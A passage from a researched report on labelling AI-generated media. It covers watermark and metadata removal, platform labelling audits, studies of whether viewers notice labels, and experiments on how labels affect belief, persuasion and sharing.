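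Instagram labelled one image in seven in March and every file from the three companies in September, a change too large to be chance even with so few files. It had apparently ignored Content Credentials in the spring but labelled files marked with them in September, so it had probably started reading them. The figures for TikTok and YouTube are consistent with a modest improvement or none.

Generators have also improved. The Post reported in 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. The Sora video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 had Content Credentials but still no visible watermark.

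The removal of metadata has changed much less. The platforms deleted the Content Credentials from the Post's video in 2025, and they were still deleting most metadata in September 2026. Better labelling at the first upload therefore does little for viewers who see a clip after someone reposts it on another platform.

### Removal on purpose

Visible marks are the easiest labels to remove deliberately, because anyone can see where they are. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a moving logo on every video. Within days, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found about half a dozen websites offering to remove the logo. Its reporters tried three, and all worked. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable, because the same thing had happened after earlier generators added visible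 marks.

Metadata is also easy to lose. Ordinary uploads strip it by accident, so removing it deliberately takes little skill. A file that has lost its provenance manifest looks the same as the millions of files that never had one.

Invisible watermarks last longer, but they help only people who have a working detector. In *AI Fools Itself*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether three chatbots could identify AI-made videos. They made 20 videos that advanced false claims, using Sora, a video generator from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. They then asked each chatbot two questions per video about whether it was real or AI-made, and counted refusals to answer as failures. When the visible logo was present, Gemini always identified the videos as AI-made, while ChatGPT failed on 7.5 per cent of the prompts and Grok on 30 per cent.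 After the testers removed the logo, Gemini failed on 77.5 per cent, ChatGPT on 92.5 per cent and Grok on 95 per cent.

According to the Post, OpenAI had put an invisible mark in Sora videos but kept the detector for internal use. The chatbots seem to have relied mostly on the visible logo, so removing it would also have made them less useful to a viewer who asked for a second opinion. Gemini did much better on Google's own images, recognising all five that the testers tried after removing the visible mark, because it could check for Google's watermark. The test covered only those five images and did not include a serious attempt to destroy the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that machine-readable marks are often still easy to remove.

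### Who removes labels

The people with the most reason to remove a label are those who want viewers to believe the fake. A satirist who fakes a politician's confession usually wants the audience to know it is a joke, or at least loses little if they find out, but a swindler who uses the same clip to damage a real candidate needs viewers to believe it. So labels tend to stay on honest content and disappear from the deceptive content they were meant to identify. Even when most AI content is labelled, labels can offer almost no protection against deliberate deception.

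The overall labelling rate can be fairly high even when most deceptive clips reach viewers without a label. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of 1,000 AI-made clips come from honest publishers and 100 from deceivers, and that labels reach viewers on 80 per cent of the honest clips and 10 per cent of the deceptive ones. The overall rate is then 73 per cent, but 90 of the 100 deceptive clips reach viewers unlabelled. If the rate for honest clips rose to 95 per cent, the overall rate would rise to 86.5 per cent, but the same 90 deceptive clips would still be unlabelled.

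The audit offers some indirect evidence that labels are removed. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that AI content was labelled much more often when it came from the AI search terms than from the risk terms, and someone who captions a video "madewithai" is not hiding its origin. But removal may have little to do with this difference. Creators who are open about using AI may tick the platform's disclosure box more often, or a caption that mentions AI may prompt the platform's own systems to add a label. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

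In their upload experiment, nobody tried to remove anything from the 17 files, so the 61 per cent labelling rate describes cooperative uploaders. The rate is presumably lower for people who strip their files first. A deceiver may not need to strip anything, since two of the 17 files had only a visible watermark when generated, and Farid expects that somebody will always release another model without safeguards.

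Selection also affects content that was honestly labeled at first. Hundreds of people share the satirist's labeled clip of the mayor. Most of them may keep the label because they are sharing a joke. Someone who crops it out is more likely to hope the next audience will take the confession seriously, and the cropped copy may spread further among people who have never heard of the satirist.

The Talarico ad is one exception to this pattern. Its sponsor, a party committee, convincingly simulated an opponent's speech but still included a small label. A party committee has a public identity, lawyers and legal duties, and it can still be held responsible after the election for what it published. An anonymous account has none of these, so the threat of a penalty for omitting the label deters it much less.

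### Raising the cost of removal

Defenders of labelling can accept all this and reply that labels only need to be troublesome to remove. A file can carry a visible mark, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and the platform can also run its own detector. Somebody who crops out a caption would then leave the other marks in place. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that metadata still works against less persistent uploaders, even though it won't stop dedicated ones. She and Farid argued that easy removal was no reason to give up watermarks.

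Putting several marks on a file does help against casual removal, which may well be the most common kind. Suppose a file has three marks and a remover has an even chance of defeating each. If the chances are independent, at least one mark survives seven times out of eight. They are probably not independent, because a person who knows how to defeat a watermark is also likely to know about metadata. Layers therefore help most against people who remove one mark without realising there are others.

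These marks also work only if the platform checks for at least one of them. The still image from OpenAI in the September experiment carried ordinary metadata, Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark and a signal that OpenAI's own tool could verify. All four were intact, but TikTok still did not label the image. A fifth mark would have helped only if TikTok checked for it.

Platforms are working on this side of the problem. In July 2026, TikTok joined the steering committee of the body behind Content Credentials and said it was expanding its detection of AI content (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). X began testing automatic detection and tagging in November (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that a sharply higher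 share of YouTube posts uploaded from July onwards had labels. YouTube also labelled one test video in which the researchers had found no machine-readable mark. This is promising because a detector that needs no mark could catch a file stripped of all its marks.

Such detectors make mistakes, and a false label on a genuine video can also do harm. YouTube therefore lets creators remove labels that its internal system has applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as signed metadata. This protects honest creators from false labels, but once the metadata is gone, any label on the swindler's clip comes from the internal system, so the swindler can remove it too.

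## How often viewers notice a label

A stranger can scroll past the mayor clip without taking in the words "AI-generated", even when they are still on it and plainly visible. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on what counts as noticing.

### Looking, recalling and recognising

Researchers measure whether viewers notice a label in three ways. They use eye trackers to record whether a viewer's gaze rests on the label. They use recall questions to ask the viewer afterwards whether there was a label, and recognition questions to ask what the viewer took the content to be, such as a real recording or an AI-made one.

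The three measures give different rates because each records something that can happen without the others. A viewer can look at a two-word label for a fraction of a second and form no memory of it, or read a label and forget it before answering the questions. A viewer who never saw the label can still recognise a clumsy fake from a mangled hand.

Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible transparency*, measured what the same people looked at and what they later recalled. They asked 177 students to browse a mock Facebook feed as they normally would. One of its seven posts was an advertisement from a German political party, carrying one of three labels: Facebook's old "Sponsored", its newer "Sponsored – paid for by" with the party's name, or the newer wording with a blue frame around the whole post. Afterwards the researchers asked how many of the posts had been sponsored, and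 counted "one" as correct.

| Label | Students | Looked at the label | Recalled one sponsored post | Recall among those who looked | Recall among those who did not look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 103 | 36% | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by" | 39 | 41% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| The same words in a blue frame | 35 | 43% | 49% | 73% | 30% |

(The last column and the two smaller group sizes follow from the published percentages.)

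Among students shown either of Facebook's own labels, those who looked at the label did no better on the recall question than those who didn't. So many of the correct answers were probably guesses, or inferences from the fact that a party had written the post. The blue frame hardly changed how many students looked at the label, but it greatly increased how many answered correctly. Some of them may have seen the frame in their peripheral vision, which an eye tracker would not count as looking at the words.

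Jost and colleagues also asked students in the two smaller groups how strongly the post came across as an advertisement. The average was 3.1 out of 5 with Facebook's newer label and 3.9 with the frame, which is fairly high given how few had looked at either. They suggest that students could tell from the content that the post was an advertisement. Viewers of a good deepfake can't tell from its content that it is fake.

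Recall questions can also overstate how many people notice a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8 per cent of participants who were shown an AI label before a chatbot conversation later remembered it. But 29.5 per cent of the control group, which was shown no label, also reported seeing one. These false reports matter most when recall is low. Suppose half the participants in another study report seeing a label, and those who missed it say they saw it as often as this control group did. The share who noticed it is then (0.50 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295), or about 29 per cent.

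People may also remember seeing labels without remembering which items carried them. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90 per cent of participants said they had seen warning labels on headlines, but on average they correctly recalled only 60 per cent of the headlines that carried one. Someone who remembers seeing AI labels may therefore still believe a fake that carried one.

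### Eye-tracking studies of AI labels

Eye-tracking research on AI labels is recent, and most of it is about how a label changes the way people read or look rather than how many people miss it.

For *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people on a research campus to read news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Participants read four articles without a disclosure, then eight that opened with either a one-line notice or a detailed paragraph. They made about 222 eye movements per article with the one-line notice, compared with 187 with the paragraph. The researchers think the short notice made readers wonder what the AI had done and search the article for signs of it. The measurements cover the whole page, so they cannot show how many people looked at the notice.

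In the study, six of the 40 participants (15 per cent) said in interviews that they had missed or skipped the disclosure in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it before the article. This is a rough figure, but the share is presumably a good deal higher among people scrolling for fun.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tracked gaze on the label itself. Sixty students at a high school in Henan, China, viewed chatbot replies and news posts with AI-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw simple labels and a third saw detailed ones. On the news posts, students looked longer at the simple label, "Image is AI-generated", than at the detailed one, which explained how the AI had learned and urged caution. On the chatbot replies, students looked longer at the detailed label.

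The researchers adjusted viewing times for the size of each area on the screen, which may have put the wordier notice at a disadvantage. Average times also reveal little about how many students missed the label, because an average of half a second could mean that every student looked at it for half a second, or that half of them read it for a full second and the rest never looked.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 people looked at 240 faces for four seconds each. Half the faces were AI-made. Some pictures had a small white box in the bottom right-hand corner that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", whether or not that was true. When an AI-made face had a label, participants' eyes paused on the picture about 4 per cent more often, but for less time at each pause.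 Labels barely changed the number of pauses on real faces.

Electrical recordings from the scalp suggested that participants also took in what the label said. A brain response associated with re-evaluation was larger when the label contradicted the face's real origin, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Mitrevska and colleagues did not count how often people looked at the label. They note that people spend less than four seconds on each item in a feed.

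In two laboratory studies of advertising, AI labels did attract viewers' attention. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) found that labels about AI origin caught viewers' eyes early and drew attention away from the rest of the advertisement. *AI Disclosure in Advertising* (Yoo and Park, 2026) found that a disclosure led people to look less at the model's face and more at the product, so at least some of them almost certainly noticed it. Neither study establishes what share of viewers would notice a label outside a laboratory.

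### Scrolling through a feed

In a realistic test, people would scroll through a mixed feed without being told about the labels, and researchers would then check who had noticed them. There seems to be little or no published work of this kind on AI labels.

Researchers have come closer to measuring this with advertising labels. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tracked the eyes of 152 regular Instagram users as they scrolled freely through a mock feed of 29 posts, eight of them sponsored, for up to 1 minute 50 seconds. On average, their eyes paused five times on a sponsored post and 6.5 times on an ordinary one. People who looked at the "Sponsored" label early often lost interest in the post straight away. But when the researchers replayed the recordings and asked participants what they had been thinking, some said they hadn't been aware of the labels until late in the session.

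If AI labels worked the same way, viewers who noticed the label on the mayor clip might leave at once, before watching the confession. The people who watched a fake longest would then include a disproportionate number who had missed the label and didn't know the clip was fake.

### Lessons from sponsored articles

The best evidence on missed labels comes from research on native advertising, paid articles that look like a publication's own. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In one, only 17 of 242 people (7 per cent) identified a labelled article as advertising. Readers were seven times as likely to do so when the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it contained phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by".

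In the other experiment, which used eye tracking, 17 per cent of viewers identified the article as advertising. Ninety per cent looked at the label when it was in the middle of the page, 60 per cent when it was at the bottom, and only 40 per cent when it was at the top, where US regulators had recommended putting labels on printed advertisements of this kind. Readers may go straight to the headline and skip whatever is above it, whereas a label in the middle interrupts them.

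In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) tested the wording and size of disclosure labels on a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most read a Bank of America-sponsored article about mobile banking, and only 9 per cent of those readers recognised it as advertising.

| Feature of the label | Less noticeable version | More noticeable version |
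|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content": 3.4% recognised the advertisement | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor: 12.0% |
| Size and colour | Small, light grey text: 5.5% | Larger text in a red box: 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent: 6.6% | Present: 10.5% |

Even when the rate doubled or tripled, about nine in ten readers still did not recognize the article as advertising. Some of this may be due to the strict test, in which participants had to say that the page contained advertising and then, when asked where, identify the article itself. Amazeen and Wojdynski accept that some people may have thought the question was only about banner ads. Younger and better-educated readers recognized the advertising more often, so the people who missed the label were not a random selection.

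Viewers who look at a label may still not learn what it is meant to tell them. In an eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, Binford found that participants looked at Facebook's newer label on political advertisements, but that its wording did not help them work out who had paid for the advertisements.

The effects of wording, size and position probably carry over to AI labels, since they depend on how people read a screen. The percentages carry over less well, because AI labels should be easier to notice. "AI-generated" states the relevant fact directly, while readers have to know that "sponsored" means somebody paid. AI labels are also newer, and people have spent years learning to ignore anything that looks like advertising.

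However, unlike a photorealistic AI depiction of a mayor, a sponsored article usually contains clues such as a company's name and a flattering tone, so a reader can recognise it without the label. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had included an AI summary. The paper suggests that the label's small type may have been one reason. Participants who failed to recognise the summary spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, so they had not simply rushed.

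Instagram's results in September 2026 implied that about 49 per cent of test uploads had a directly visible label. If viewers look at a visible AI label about as often as the students looked at Facebook's newer advertising label (41 per cent of the time), then as a rough estimate only one viewer in five would look at a label (0.49 × 0.41 ≈ 0.20), even when the uploader had done nothing to remove it.

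### A small label on a political deepfake

The Republican advertisement against James Talarico carried a small "AI-generated" label in the lower right corner. Mitrevska and colleagues put their labels in the same corner and calculated that participants had to move their eyes away from the centre of the face to read them. Their participants were looking at a still photograph, whereas viewers of the advertisement had a moving, talking face to watch. Anyone listening while looking elsewhere could not have read the label.

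Keeping a small label on screen longer gives viewers more chances to see it, but may help less than expected. In the mock Facebook feed, the label stayed beside the party's advertisement the whole time. Students looked at the advertisement for an average of 14 seconds, but most never looked at the label.

A sponsor who wants viewers to believe a fake has a reason to choose a label that is easy to miss. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence that publishers made the labels on sponsored articles less prominent after advertisers complained that they were too recognisable. If a rule requires a label but sets no standard for its size or position, a campaign can comply and still expect many voters not to notice it.

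### Why most experiments cannot measure missed labels

Most experiments on AI labels use forced exposure, in which researchers make participants see the label and then measure its effect. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the disclosure and excluded the six who had missed or skipped it. Their results therefore describe only people who noticed the disclosure. The exclusion was reasonable, because a notice cannot change how somebody reads an article if they never read the notice.

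A study's design can nearly force participants to see a label, even without an instruction to look at it. A participant who sees one post on an otherwise empty page has little else to look at. Unlike someone scrolling through a feed, the people who viewed the 240 faces also had to judge, after each one, whether AI had made it, so the label was an obvious thing to check.

If a label affects only the people who notice it, its average effect on everyone who sees a clip is its effect on those people multiplied by the share who notice. For example, if noticing the label made viewers 20 percentage points less likely to believe the mayor's confession, and 40 per cent noticed it, belief would fall by only 8 points across the whole audience. Even this may overstate the effect, because people who check labels may be more sceptical to begin with, so some of them might have doubted the confession anyway.

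Forced exposure is still a sensible way to test whether a label affects people who read it. If they believe a fake just as firmly after reading the label, making it bigger will not help. A platform could also force exposure by covering a clip with a notice until the viewer taps to continue. This would keep viewers from missing a label set in small type in a corner, at least until they learned to tap without reading. Some readers of the AI-assisted news articles already expected to skip long disclosures, which they compared to cookie banners.

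## How a noticed label changes belief and persuasion

Researchers measure four effects on someone who has read the label on the mayor clip. The viewer may accept that AI made the clip, stop believing that a mayor confessed, be less persuaded of the clip's point, or become less willing to share it. Labels are very good at convincing people that AI made something. Their effects on the other three outcomes are smaller, and some experiments find none.

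### Believing that AI made it

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information about the author.

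Of the participants told nothing about who wrote the argument, 31 per cent thought it was AI. That rose to 94.6 per cent among those told that AI wrote it. Of those falsely told that a human expert wrote it, 89.3 per cent believed the label. Participants evidently relied on the label without checking it against the text, so they believed a false label almost as often as a true one.

The result for pictures was similar but weaker. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people recruited online in August 2024. Everyone saw eight social media images of people, half political and half from entertainment. Four were AI-made or edited and four were real. One group saw no labels, and each of the other ten saw a single design on all eight images, including the real ones.

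Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to believe that AI had created or significantly altered each image. All ten label designs raised the ratings. A plain "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image was the most effective, raising the average by 0.445 standard deviations, to 3.5. The same words above the image with a diamond-shaped icon did nearly as well (0.418). Designs that used the word "Deepfake" did worse, partly because some participants weren't sure that it meant AI. Participants trusted a detailed Content Credentials label most, but it was among the less effective at raising their belief that AI was involved.

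An average of 3.5 is only slightly above the midpoint, so even the best design left many people unsure. Some had good reason to be unsure, because they recognised real photographs among the labelled images. The researchers removed anyone who failed a question about what the label said, so the uncertainty did not come from missing the label.

### Believing the claim

Someone can accept that AI made a picture and still believe what it shows. Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in two experiments in late 2023, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post, drawn from a set of 14 in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Every post had an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

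All label types combined lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about 58 per cent of people who saw no label in the first experiment believed the claim more than the average person who saw one. If the labels had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

This is a small effect, considering that an AI-made image is no evidence that the event in it took place. Part of the reason is that the label was a small banner under the image, and some participants said they hadn't noticed it at first. Others may have doubted the post anyway, so the label had less belief to reduce. Each post also had a caption that stated the claim, and a reader could dismiss the image but still believe the caption.

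Labels also reduce belief in text, but only slightly. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points.

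Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on 3,861 people in Britain chosen at random from postal addresses, a better sample than most researchers in this field use. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4 per cent of the scale's range.

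The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The published figures imply a drop of about 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging. They now suspect that part of the label's effect came from unfamiliarity with generative AI, since in mid-2024 about half the people they asked had heard little or nothing about it. If they are right, the same label may have less effect today.

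### Being persuaded

Reading one of the arguments that Gallegos and colleagues used moved people's views of the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made no detectable difference. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. So the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 18 per cent of the persuasive effect (1.73 ÷ 9.74), and it may have removed none.

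The human label was not clearly more persuasive than the AI label. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it. Excluding participants who hadn't believed their label did not change the comparison between the AI label and no label.

However, the label in this experiment described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which may have offset any distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues chose this description because AI companies advertise their models in similar terms, but they accept that a plainer or more sceptical label might work differently.

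The messages were also factual arguments. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers used persuasion techniques based on evidence and expert endorsement, and corrected factual errors in the text. They deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views.

A reader can judge an argument of this kind without knowing who wrote it. Good evidence for paying student-athletes is just as good when an AI model has assembled it, so a reader who is still persuaded after seeing the label may be responding sensibly.

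The mayor clip makes no argument and is convincing only because it looks like a recording of something that happened. A viewer who learns that AI made it has no reason left to believe the confession happened. So the result from Gallegos and colleagues doesn't show that labels fail against fabricated events. It is much more relevant to a lobbyist's AI-written leaflet, which may be nearly as persuasive with a label.

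Wang and colleagues also found no effect on persuasion. Their label left support for basic income unchanged (a difference of 0.022 points on a five-point scale), although it slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. Their sample was better than Gallegos and colleagues' sample, but their test of persuasion was weaker. Every participant read an article about basic income, so the experiment can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind, or therefore whether there was any persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

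The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. The review also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

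These may be exceptions to a general pattern of little or no difference between AI and human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found the two about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions. That analysis covers newscasts and live chats as well as written messages, so it is only indirect evidence about labels.

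### Sharing it

In two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, a plain AI label changed people's stated willingness to share a post by −0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", made people less willing to share.

Gamage and colleagues found no significant change in liking, commenting or sharing either. But even without labels, their participants had little interest in sharing the images. Their average willingness to share was 1.85 out of 5 for entertainment images and 2.23 for political ones. When most people have already chosen one of the lowest answers, a label can't reduce the average by much.

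Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label made people less willing to share headlines, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement with labelled content fell, so the question is still open. Surveys also measure only what people think they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real feed.

People's willingness to share information is hard to change, even with warnings about whether it is true. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, an experiment on news headlines, every type of warning reduced trust in false information, but only some made people less willing to share it.

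### When a label seemed to help false posts

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, published in the Journal of Science Communication, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, four true and four false. ChatGPT wrote all the posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Each post appeared at random either without a label or with a red line at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

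The label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but it raised the credibility of the false ones. The published coefficients don't make the size of the rise clear, but they seem to imply about 0.7 points. That would be more than four times the change in perceived accuracy that Wang and colleagues found, also on a five-point scale.

Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite for both kinds of post. After seeing the results, they proposed that people think of AI as objective but cold, so the label might make a false claim sound more factual and a careful explanation less convincing. They add that favourable attitudes to AI in China may have strengthened the effect.

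A simpler explanation is that the label merely made some participants less sure of themselves, so they gave ratings nearer the middle of the scale. Before the experiment, Lin and Zhang tested draft posts on 50 people and kept only false posts with an average rating between 1.5 and 2.5 and true posts rated above 3.5. A shift toward the middle would therefore lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false posts, even if nobody thought that AI was objective.

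The researchers had also told participants that some of the posts were incorrect, so participants may have taken a red notice on only some posts as a clue and guessed what it meant. The experiment also measured credibility with a single question per post and covered only two topics.

A similar experiment did not find the effect. Li and Yang (2024, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*) recruited 800 people from the same Chinese online panel in April 2024, while Lin and Zhang were collecting their data. Half saw four health-related texts labelled "Content generated by AI", and half saw the same texts without labels. On a seven-point scale, the average perceived accuracy of the false news item was 4.640 with the label and 4.638 without it, and that of the false advertisement was 3.718 with the label and 3.695 without it. With 400 people in each group,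 the experiment would very likely have detected a rise anywhere near as large as the one Lin and Zhang's coefficients imply.

Li and Yang did find one possible sign of the same pattern. The label made people slightly less willing to share the true items and slightly more willing to share the false news item. They report in the text that this difference between true and false content was statistically significant, but in their table the significant result is for the difference between news and advertising. The group averages fit the text better, so the table's rows are probably mislabelled.

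Li and Yang's participants saw labels on either every post or none, so the labels could not help them tell posts apart. In Lin and Zhang's experiment, only some posts were labelled, as in a real feed. This difference could affect the results. Li and Yang also recruited the labelled group first and the unlabelled group afterwards, which is a weaker design than assigning people at random.

Other studies, however, give little support to the idea that AI labels make falsehoods more credible. In the American and British experiments, labels reduced belief in misleading images and lowered ratings of both true and false headlines. Lin and Zhang's study is worth repeating with posts whose credibility ratings start near the middle of the scale, so that they could move equally far in either direction. Its result is not yet a good reason to stop labelling false content.

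### Why "AI-generated" does not mean "false"

The small effects on belief make more sense given that "AI-generated" describes only how an item was made. Mitrevska and colleagues observe that a source label puts an item in a category, so viewers must judge for themselves whether items in that category are likely to be true.

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label did not make people sceptical if they were told that AI had polished the article's style or written a first draft. It did if they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or if they were given no definition. People who see the bare label apparently assume that AI did all the work without supervision, so they trust the headline less.

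A "False" label lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points, about three and a half times as much as the AI label, so participants did not treat the AI label as another way of saying "false". Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI-made content as false, not merely as AI-generated.

Wittenberg and colleagues compared process labels with harm labels, and also tested labels that combined the two.

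| Label | Type | Experiment | Change in belief in the claim (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | Process | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | Harm | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | Some of each | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered | Process | December 2023 | about −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | Harm | December 2023 | about −0.21 |
| Generated using AI | Process | December 2023 | about −0.23 |
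| Altered, and could mislead | Both | December 2023 | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | Both | December 2023 | −0.34 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages and interaction terms.)

Most of these differences are too small to be sure of, because each estimate could be off by about 0.1. "Manipulated" did clearly better than "AI-Generated" in the first experiment, but "False" did not. In the second, a warning that the image could mislead people was no more effective than a statement that AI had made it. Combining the two had the largest effect, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

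The "False" label outperformed the AI label by a much wider margin for headlines than for images. A likely reason is that readers can infer less from AI's involvement in a headline. AI can write an accurate headline about a real event, so knowing that AI was involved reveals little about whether the headline is true. But a realistic AI-generated picture of an event can't be a photograph of it. Viewers who know this already have good reason not to treat a picture labeled as AI-generated as evidence, so a "False" label adds less.

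A vague warning may be no better than a plain process label. Participants in the second experiment rated the label "generated using artificial intelligence" as more helpful for judging whether the content was true than the warning that it "could mislead people". The warning could apply to almost anything, while the process label gives viewers a definite fact about the content's origin that they can draw a conclusion from.

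Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested another cautious wording on 105 university students, who looked at AI-made images of subjects such as protests and mountains. The most detailed label added that the image might not accurately represent real events. Students found it clearer and more informative than a basic "AI-generated" label, but they were no less willing to share the images and found them about as believable with either label. The sample was small and every AI image had some kind of label, so the experiment shows only that the extra sentence added little to an existing label.

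### Wording the label on the mayor clip

The satirist can therefore choose words that describe how the clip was made or words that deny what it shows. A single word tends to do only one of these. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports Epstein and colleagues' finding that people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Those two labels would be unfair to a satirist who is openly joking.

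Each possible label also leaves a viewer free to go on believing something false.

| Label on the mayor clip | What a viewer who believes the label could still think |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | A mayor did confess, and the clip is a reconstruction |
| "May not represent real events" | The confession may be genuine |
| "Manipulated" | A mayor said something similar, and someone altered the recording |
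| "Satire" | A mayor really took a bribe, and the clip makes fun of it |
| "This confession never happened" | The mayor exists, and may have taken a bribe without confessing |
| "Satire: this mayor does not exist" | Mayors in general are corrupt |

The wording allows these interpretations, but they are not measured reactions. Many viewers would see "AI-generated" on a mayor's confession and conclude that it was fake. But the satirist can't count on this, so "this mayor does not exist" is safer. Adding "made with AI" would explain how a nonexistent man came to appear on video, and results from Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that giving both kinds of information works at least as well as giving one.

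The wording is harder to get right if the mayor is real. The clip then suggests both that he took a bribe and that he admitted it. With the label "This confession never happened", the satirist denies only the admission. To deal with the bribe, the satirist would have to add something like "There is no evidence that the mayor took a bribe", which repeats the accusation. Some viewers may believe the whole label and still think less of the mayor.

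## Why a fake keeps influencing people who know it is fake

Someone who believes the label and still thinks less of the mayor shows what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's judgement after they have accepted that it is false.

Psychologists first studied the effect in written news. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but according to a later correction the closet had been empty. Readers generally remembered the correction when asked about it, but many still blamed the paint and gas when asked why the fire was so intense. They did this much less often if the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

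### Memory, missing explanations and feeling

One explanation is that people remember both the false item and its correction, and a question about the fire may bring back the gas cylinders more readily than the retraction. Repetition could make this worse. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* describes an international study of repetition, not corrections. Its researchers think that repeated information becomes familiar, and so easier for the brain to process.

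Other psychologists think the effect arises because people build a mental model of an event and a retraction leaves a gap in it, an account described in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026). The gap is uncomfortable, so people fill it with whatever they have, including the retracted claim. This account fits the warehouse experiment well, because arson gave people another explanation for the fire.

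Pictures may also affect a viewer's feelings before the viewer has judged whether they are real. Someone who watches a man smirk about a bribe may dislike him at once. Learning that the scene is fake corrects the belief that it happened, but the dislike may remain if it never depended on that belief.

The best way to label a fake depends on which of these explanations is right. If people fail to remember that the clip is fake, a reminder when they make a decision should help. If the correction leaves a gap in their understanding of events, the label should explain what really happened or why somebody made the fake. If the influence comes from the feelings the clip provokes, better wording may do little once they have watched it.

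### A fake confession with a warning in front of it

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the effect in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a clip much like the satirist's. They ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

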